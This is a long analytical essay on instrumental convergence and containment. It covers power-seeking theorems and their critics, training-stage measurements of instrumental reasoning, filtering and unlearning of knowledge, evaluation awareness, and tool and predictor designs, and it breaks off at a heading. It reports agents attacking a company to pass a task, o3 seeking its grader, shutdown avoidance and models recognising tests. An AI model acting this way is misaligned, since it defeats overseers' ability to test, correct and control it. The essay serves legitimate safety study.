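Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a mathematical version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The main idea can be shown with an agent choosing between two doors, where the left door leads to one room and the right door leads to a hallway with three. The agent can't go back through a door, and it stays forever in the first room it enters. We don't know how much reward each room gives, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each room is then equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the right door three times in four. If the left door stands for being switched off, an agent that cares about which room it ends up in will usually avoid that door. With 99 rooms on the right, the agent would avoid the left door 99 per cent of the time.

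The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the rooms put the 4 behind the right door. Turner and colleagues use "most" in roughly this sense. For any reward function, they count the ways to rearrange its rewards among the states. If the possible futures after one action contain a copy of those after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

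They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions of (best total reward from the state − reward for being in it now)

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the best of three rooms.

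The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular final state, and these models often treat shutdown as a single final state. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends immediately if a ghost catches the player, while escaping leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most look nothing like the game's normal scoring.

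The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and behaviour that is optimal for its reward function. They also require a symmetry in the environment, where one set of options contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually hide some information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

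Even an optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that gives it more power. In one example, an agent can go to a place that keeps three final states within reach, or head straight for two of the three. If rewards are evenly spread, the first option gives the agent a power of 3/4 and the second gives it 2/3. But two times in three, the best final state is one of the two the agent can reach directly, so going through the more powerful position would only delay it.

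An optimal policy could be an enormous table of responses, so the theorems require neither planning nor strategic awareness.

### Thorstad's objections

Even if power would help an agent, the agent may not seek it if that means sacrificing other things it cares about. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to pursue one.

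Anyone arguing for catastrophe must also show that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove the much weaker claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open. A robot can keep its options open by not breaking a vase, for example, without threatening anyone. They conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this.

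Thorstad also questions what we can learn from counting reward functions. Suppose an agent can help an old woman, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts, three quarters of the arrangements will rank one of the harmful acts highest. But this is no reason to expect harm from an agent with even moderate moral motivation. Developers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling values. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for bad power-seeking. That is plausible, since OpenAI failed to specify a reward that captured what it wanted even in a boat-racing game, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

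One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent might count sheep in a slightly different way. If there are seven such states behind the left door and still three rooms behind the right, the best final state is on the left 70 per cent of the time, so most reward functions would send the agent to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including when they face shutdown. If the agent really would enter Dreamland, developers would have an easy way to make it harmless.

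I think this shows that the number of end states depends too much on how the modeller divides up the world. The same problem affects the claim that an agent would avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state among many. A better reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown is that it wants something in the outside world and predicts that it won't get it while switched off. Counting states alone can't provide that reason, because it depends on what the agent wants.

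Another complaint is that the models describe agents clever enough to overcome humanity but represent their thinking with simple reinforcement learning. Thorstad quotes a reply from Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who speculated in 2022 that advanced agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that training with different rewards would produce different goals. If so, the theory might apply to those internal goals. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

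Thorstad raises similar objections to an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among regions of a universe. The agent takes resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever they are useful elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad notes that the weight the agent gives to the human region is an input to the model. With a large enough weight, the agent would move resources towards people.

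Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using decision theory to conclude that the thesis has at least some truth but may not predict very much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. A laboratory is more useful than a fleet of ships for curing a disease, but not for moving grain. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controls everything has both the laboratory and the ships.

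### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent who is perfectly rational but whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving every way the world could turn out a random value, with the values independent and symmetric around the same average. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If she has three options, she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

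This is consistent with the case of the four rooms, where three of Sia's four complete plans begin with the right door. Gallow agrees that random desires favour actions that leave more choices for later, but he denies that this is the same as favouring survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

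He finds two more biases. Sia favours plans that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she favours keeping her present desires. To see why, suppose that she can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them and be certain to choose *a*. Keeping them gives her two possible outcomes and changing them gives her one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, one of the first two is best in two thirds of cases.

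*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the usual argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals. It argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist makes no mistake by skipping piano practice. This is a good point about what rationality requires, but a planner that predicts the consequences of losing its goal could still try to keep it.

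Gallow argues that random desires would not generally favour most of the goals on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition and self-preservation. But he assumes only for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires would be random. His method gives as much weight to a dislike of using extra memory as to a wish to finish a calculation. Developers train agents to get results, and an agent that cares mostly about results has fewer reasons to turn down useful resources than Sia, his hypothetical agent with random desires. Training could also give it scruples that Sia lacks. So his argument counts more against predicting power-seeking from rationality alone than from particular kinds of training.

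### Short jobs and long ones

Short, bounded objectives give an agent little reason to seek power. Gallow points out that if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery. Turner and colleagues have a similar result for γ = 0, when an agent cares only about the reward at the next step. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, leading to more options no longer makes an action more likely to be optimal.

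The length of the job matters because power usually takes time to acquire. Suppose an agent can process one file an hour, or spend ten hours getting a second computer and then process two an hour. In *T* hours, it can finish *T* files without the second computer or 2(*T* − 10) with it, so the computer is worth getting only if the job lasts more than 20 hours. Getting it would reduce the agent's output from 12 files to 4 on a 12-hour job, but raise it from 168 to 316 on a week-long job.

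Bostrom makes some of his claims conditional in this way. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* quotes him as saying that an agent would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence "at least" in the special case where its goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

However, a bounded task is not always safe. The agents in the July incident needed only a passing score, yet hundreds of them attacked another company. If the ordinary way to finish a small job is blocked, as it was for many of them, an agent may have a reason to seek more access than the job would normally need, though it would have no use for further power once the job was done. Developers are also giving agents longer tasks, so fewer of their objectives will be small enough for this objection to apply.

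### Whether planners seek to know more

Instrumental convergence could also help explain how a system becomes strategically aware. Understanding its circumstances helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Omohundro claimed that goal-seeking systems would have a drive to model their own operation. If so, a developer who builds a planner with little awareness may later find that it has acquired more.

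Suppose an agent has to run a long calculation on one of two computer clusters, one of which will close tonight for maintenance. It will finish half the time if it guesses which cluster to use, but almost always if it first takes a minute to read the maintenance calendar. This is true whether the calculation is about proteins or share prices. The calendar may also list who runs the clusters and when those people switch them off, and the agent would learn this without looking for it.

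Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent gains power just by learning what its actions do. An environment has five final states, two of which require actions that the agent would practically never discover by chance. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states can expect 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five can expect 0.83.

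But information helps an agent only if it could change what the agent does and is worth the effort of getting it. An agent on its way to buy milk has no reason to study the shop's history. An agent must also be able to represent the question. AlphaGo, for example, can't plan to find out who controls its electricity. Planning is therefore more likely to extend a system's existing strategic awareness than to create it from nothing. Language models are better placed to extend theirs because they have a great deal of relevant knowledge from pretraining.

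Gallow also doubts that random desires would favour cognitive enhancement. Sia can't predict what she would choose after becoming cleverer, so enhancing herself may leave more to chance. And he describes a case in which Sia gives up paperclips, the only thing she wants, to remain ignorant. A perfect predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if it expected her to hand over one tomorrow. She follows a version of decision theory on which she will hand over the paperclip if she doesn't know the prediction, but keep it if she does. If she learns the prediction, she expects to end up with nothing. If she gives up 90 paperclips today to avoid learning it, she ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

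This is less contrived than it sounds, because developers can run copies of a model to see what it will do. Prediction is therefore more practical for AI systems than for people. Such cases are still exceptions, and an agent working on a long and varied job would usually benefit from knowing more about its computers, its deadlines and the people it depends on.

The evidence from real systems fits this idea but doesn't confirm it. When OpenAI's o3 searched for the grader, it may have been planning to get useful information, or training may have rewarded a habit of thinking about graders.

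### Sixteen versions of one model

If reinforcement learning generally pushes models towards instrumental goals, models should pursue those goals more often as training continues. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this by comparing 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with about 7 billion weights, from different points in its training. The model went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

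Each version answered the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which covers topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5.

| Version | Answers counted, out of 76 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
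| Preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall. But more than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 may be noise, because the versions just before and after it scored much lower. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent for the final model.

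The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Preliminary results for a model with 32 billion weights also show a fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

The scores measure what the model wrote, so they don't show whether it had any of these goals. A model might write about escaping shutdown because it is playing a machine in a story, or because it was told to achieve something despite an obstacle. In 44 of the prompts, the obstacle is people. Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the wording of the prompts explained the results. Harmful language, talk of social good and humans as obstacles together accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Harmful wording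 had a measurable effect, but removing that effect left the overall fall unchanged. This makes it less likely that harmful wording caused the fall, but it doesn't rule out role-play, which can occur with any wording.

Another, more mundane possibility is that some answers from later versions were cut off before the model reached the part that would have counted. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning longer.

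Even if the fall is real, it is only modest evidence against instrumental convergence. Extra money or a longer life doesn't help a model solve a given mathematics problem, so this kind of training gives it little reason to value either. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training may not create the same pressure towards power-seeking as broader reinforcement learning. A stronger test would follow a model through training on long agentic tasks in which time, money and access to computers affect the score. It would also need comparison prompts that give the model the same role but make power useless for the task, to separate role-play from a tendency to seek power because it helps with the task.

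## Whether strategic knowledge can be kept out of a model

An agent can plan around a test or a shutdown only if it knows enough about them. Developers who want a model to plan could therefore try to limit what it knows. They could remove relevant text from the training data, control where the network stores certain knowledge as it learns, or try to erase that knowledge after training. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on biology and medicine, where it is fairly clear which knowledge to remove.

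### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to train language models that knew little about the biology behind biological weapons. They had another model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining data and 9 per cent of a smaller set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored about half. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total computation.

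The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the standard four-choice test of the models' knowledge, so the researchers instead compared the probability a model assigned to each answer on its own. By this measure, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

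Filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. However, that training took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The text they used is part of a collection of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make.

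Removing whole documents is crude, because an article about farming may contain two useful sentences about vaccines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject. They used a classifier to label each token in context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then either kept the medical tokens in the model's input without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

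Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When trained with the medical tokens blanked out, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing the computation about thirtyfold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, and one model's output described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but not at subjects less related to medicine.

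Filtering became more effective as the models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### Storing knowledge in removable weights

No classifier finds every relevant passage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method that tolerates such mistakes by collecting the unwanted knowledge in a small part of the network. Before training, they reserve some of the weights for it. What happens next depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

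- If the text is about the unwanted subject, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved weights change.
- If the text is clearly about something else, the reserved weights count as zero while the network processes it, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- If the label is uncertain, the network trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

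The method can work even on text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved weights are good at biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights, because the network already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount.

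They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. They then trained each model on biology to see how quickly it would catch up with a model that had never had that knowledge removed.

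| Method | Steps to catch up | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Removable weights | 350 | 92 million |

Removable weights therefore lasted as well as the strictest filter and lost fewer useful articles. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers judged them by how well they predicted text, not by what they could do.

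### Unlearning after training

RMU, the unlearning method in the table, trains a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activations, while other text produces much the same activations as before. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but the knowledge soon returns. It also seems to return more easily in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much medical text to undo RMU as to undo the replacement of medical tokens with blanks.

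O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so a customer could undo the protection by accident. That text probably taught the model little specialised virology, so the model probably had the knowledge all along and circuit breaking had only blocked its use.

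But circuit breaking can hinder a model from using information supplied in its prompt, which filtering can't. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use a passage about a subject filtered out of their training data. Models with circuit breaking answered correctly less often. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the passages.

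### From virology to strategic knowledge

These methods work best when the unwanted knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for them but has been less successful against toxic language. A model needs particular facts to answer a question about virology, but not to produce toxic language. Models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to push into harmful behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

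Some strategic knowledge is as specialized as virology. For example, the questions in an unpublished safety test, or the activity that triggers a monitoring system, might appear in only a few documents. But most of what a model needs to answer Carlsmith's question about resisting being switched off is ordinary knowledge of machines and people, which it could learn from repair manuals, accounts of employment disputes and novels.

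A filter that removed all knowledge of people, institutions and computers would make the model useless for a great deal of work. An assistant that schedules server maintenance, for example, has to know who can approve a shutdown and what will stop working when it happens. A model can write software or book flights without knowing much about medicine, which is also a large subject, but either task would be much harder without understanding people, institutions and computers.

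A model may also work out a fact that the filter removed, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified unnamed cities from their distances to other places. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove whatever improves medical ability. This mismatch is probably greater for strategic knowledge. A classifier can easily recognise an article about AI safety tests, but it is unlikely to flag a maintenance log that happens to show when a computer centre is unattended.

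A model can also receive strategic information after it is deployed. The biology questions with passages show how little a gap in training may matter when the answer is in the prompt. An agent that manages a company's servers may receive the manuals, a list of its own permissions and the names of the people on duty. Developers could spend millions of dollars keeping such information out of pretraining, and a customer could still supply it on the first day of use.

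### Removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They used a list of terms to filter out general discussion of AI and text about sinister non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, although the researchers say the model kept basic knowledge of AI. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

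For two other models, the researchers left the data unfiltered and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that behaved well. All the models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do. Each question offered a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would help with many goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

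| Training data | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly changed the answers and hardly affected general ability. But a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent is weak evidence of a settled preference. The questions also explained the strategic situation and spelled out both options, so they measured what the models chose after that explanation, and a model could choose better without understanding any less.

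Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Many of these examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action, understands why it might be useful and decides against it. The most successful model was therefore trained on more text about deception and power than the filtered and unfiltered models, and its advantage lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time on questions that the added examples covered, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

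These results suggest that developers may not want to remove such knowledge even where they can. A model that has never read about cheating may be worse at recognising it in its own work, and would be less useful for safety research. One commenter on *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* agreed that an AI system needs to know how alignment can fail in order to help align another.

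Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out some details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect their method to work on text about monitoring and honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, but they have not tried it. None of these studies has shown that filtering makes a model worse at recognising a test.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

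A model could know a great deal about safety tests and still behave normally in one if it didn't recognise the test. Researchers can try to prevent recognition by steering the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then steered along the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

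Steering towards the evaluator side could make models mention tests more often, but steering the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already rare. Strong steering could also damage a model, and one model sometimes returned empty answers. The researchers measured only what the models wrote about being tested, so we can't tell from these results whether steering changed how they behaved.

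Studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) review several in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. One found that steering this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or deleting reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. A third found that such edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. If a steered model behaves worse, the steering may have revealed what it would do outside a test, or it may have disrupted the model. Researchers can check for disruption by steering with equal strength in random directions.

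Suppressing awareness is also different from suppressing any mention of it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a shop assistant knows that the company sends inspectors disguised as customers, and may suspect that a particular customer is one. If the manager bans all talk of inspectors, the assistant will mention them less but will be just as good at spotting them.

Something like this may have happened between two of Anthropic's models. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic published in a system card. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3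 per cent. Those spontaneous mentions alone would suggest that the newer model was less aware of tests. However, the institute's question may have prompted the model to think about tests, so the higher figure doesn't show how often it had noticed one during the interaction.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to recognize tests without mentioning them, so that they could study this kind of awareness. They first used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but to keep using the symbol.

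On MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, 34.5 per cent of the original model's answers included a remark that it was looking at a test question. The training reduced this to 17 per cent. The model could still recognise the questions, since it added the symbol to 99.7 per cent of its answers when a prompt identified it as one of the fictional models.

The symbol is a less reliable guide elsewhere. It appeared in 14.8 per cent of answers to ordinary users. It almost never appeared in a test where the model acts as an agent in a company, even when the model was told explicitly that this was an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, using ten probes and two other types of method, but none consistently beat chance. A developer who trains a model to stop talking about tests may therefore lose the best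 available sign of awareness and have no dependable way to replace it.

### What partial measures can do

*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* argues that developers can do little about a model's situational awareness outside tests and a few special uses. They could withhold information from the model, mislead it or alter its activations, but a model that knows less about its surroundings is usually worse at its job. For example, someone who wants help with a software project gives the model all the code, the project's history and any notes because this gets them better help.

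This argument is convincing for general-purpose agents, which are what many customers want, but it applies much less to systems with a narrow job. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins can learn from data about proteins, so its developer has no information about office politics to filter out. But if adapting one general model is cheaper than building many narrow ones, as Carlsmith suggests it may be, most jobs will go to a general model that knows far more than each job requires.

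Removable weights might make this choice easier, because one training run produces both a model with the sensitive knowledge and a model without it. A developer could keep the full version for safety researchers and give most customers the version without that knowledge. So far, Shilov and colleagues have tried this only with Spanish and biology. A customer's documents could also still supply the missing knowledge.

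Developers can also withhold particular facts from a model without trying to make it ignorant in general. They can keep unpublished test questions and the details of their monitoring systems out of the training data and out of the files that agents can open. If one model has to review another's work impartially, developers can withhold the name of the company that made the other model. Measures like these barely reduce a model's usefulness, because it doesn't need the missing facts to do its work.

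Developers could make tests more realistic, which would remove the clues that reveal a test without removing any of the model's knowledge. A multiple-choice question is easy to recognise as a test, but a developer can copy tasks from real use, with the same tools and untidy files. Longer tasks are harder to make realistic because the model has more time to notice flaws in the simulation. For example, an agent that works for a week in a simulated company might notice that customers never reply at the weekend.

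An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose a model behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise, but it recognises only 70 per cent of tests. It will then misbehave in three tests in ten, where the developer can see it.

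## Whether planning can be kept out of a capable system

Developers could leave a model's knowledge intact but try to stop the model from using it to plan. They might build systems that only answer questions, reward only the steps that an overseer considers promising, or look for unwanted planning and train it away. Any of these strategies could prove technically impossible, or could work but be too expensive. Even a small added expense could lose customers to a rival that skips the precaution. The type of obstacle matters because a research breakthrough can solve a technical problem but won't stop a company from choosing a cheaper method.

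### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). An agent, as he described it, calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. For example, Google Maps works out a route, but the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI system could work the same way.

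This proposal leaves most of the planning in the system, because comparing actions by their results is most of what a planner does. Its safeguard is a person who decides whether to act. That safeguard is real when the person can understand the recommendation, as with a route, but weak when the recommendation is a 10,000-step plan for curing a disease.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sophisticated search for an answer may require planning which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. An AI tool might therefore behave like an agent while it is still working out what to recommend.

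In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. One is that agents act without waiting for people. Suppose a job takes 100 actions, and the software needs three seconds to choose each one. An agent finishes in five minutes, but if a person takes two minutes to approve each action, the job takes nearly three and a half hours.

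Agents should also be better at thinking. Methods that teach a system to choose actions in the world can also teach it to choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. If so, a company that avoids building agents altogether ends up with a tool that is less intelligent as well as slower.

Branwen's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for a hospital that requires a doctor to sign every prescription, which loses little by using a tool rather than an agent. A system that chooses what to look up next also need not have aims beyond the question it is answering. But the argument has held up well as a forecast, since developers now deliberately train models to use tools and complete long tasks.

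Eric Drexler proposed another alternative to a single powerful agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing something like translating, designing circuits, writing software or developing new services. Some of them could plan, but each would have a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, without any one system pursuing a broad goal of its own.

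One objection is that customers want the services to work together, and a company that connects them may have built something like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. Drexler could reply that people would choose the connections and could keep each job short, which gives a system less reason to seek power. This seems technically feasible, but Carlsmith argues that adapting one general model may be cheaper.

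### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is the most developed recent proposal of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals. They want to keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to estimating probabilities, and train it so that it never acquires goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. An ordinary image classifier has no such preference, but it would have one if it were trained to count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

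The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by taking a weighted average over the theories. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.6 implies that a drug will harm 10 per cent of patients, and a theory with a weight of 0.4 implies 50 per cent. The answer is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per cent, so the second theory raises the estimate of harm even though it has less weight.

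The system also treats text as evidence about its author. From the sentence "this investment is safe", it learns that someone wrote those words, and it must estimate separately whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will let it learn from people without imitating their motives. The data are fixed before training, so the system's predictions cannot change the events it is scored on.

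A strong predictor might still plan what to compute. To judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true, for example, it helps to attempt a proof, which means deciding what to try first. A later version of the design has a component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as a sketch of a proof. By Carlsmith's definition, choosing statements because they will help answer the question is a modest form of planning.

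Whether this is dangerous depends on how far the plans extend beyond answering the query. A decision to examine one lemma before another has no further purpose once the system has answered. To get a better answer by acquiring more computers, the system would have to influence the world through the probabilities it outputs, and it is designed to have no memory between queries that would let it continue such a project. Bengio and colleagues add that the network has limited computation, so using any of it to plan a takeover would make its predictions worse. This is a good argument against plans that don't help with prediction, but it doesn't rule out harmful plans that improve predictions.

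They make a similar argument about theories that contain hidden goals. Each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. But this penalty applies to the theories, not directly to the neural network that approximates the answers. They acknowledge that the threat needs more research.

Even a predictor with no goals can influence events. Suppose savers stay calm if it predicts a 5 per cent chance that their bank will fail, but withdraw their money if it predicts 90 per cent, and that either prediction would turn out to be correct. Accuracy alone then doesn't determine which one it should give. A proposed solution is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the prediction. That question has only one right answer, but the savers want to know how likely the bank actually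 is to fail, which may differ once they have seen the prediction.

### Progress on the Scientist AI

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero had $40 million from philanthropic backers, and in November 2026 the article described the honest AI as still under construction. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio plans to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

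The main advance so far is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training of this kind is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, for two reasons. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which only a tiny share of possible predictors do. Training also never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favor these dangerous predictors.

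Suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by understating the danger of 20 particular actions. If each understatement had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all 20 would occur together once in 10²⁰ training runs. But they might share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of how computer networks fail, and then all 20 could occur at once. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare the dangerous patterns are. The paper argues that these assumptions are plausible, but they are much harder to check than the mathematics.

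The safety case also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people using an honest predictor to do harm. It sets requirements for the stage that separates claims from facts, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. So it is better evidence that a capable predictor without its own goals is possible in principle than that anyone knows how to build one.

### How a loop turns a predictor into an agent

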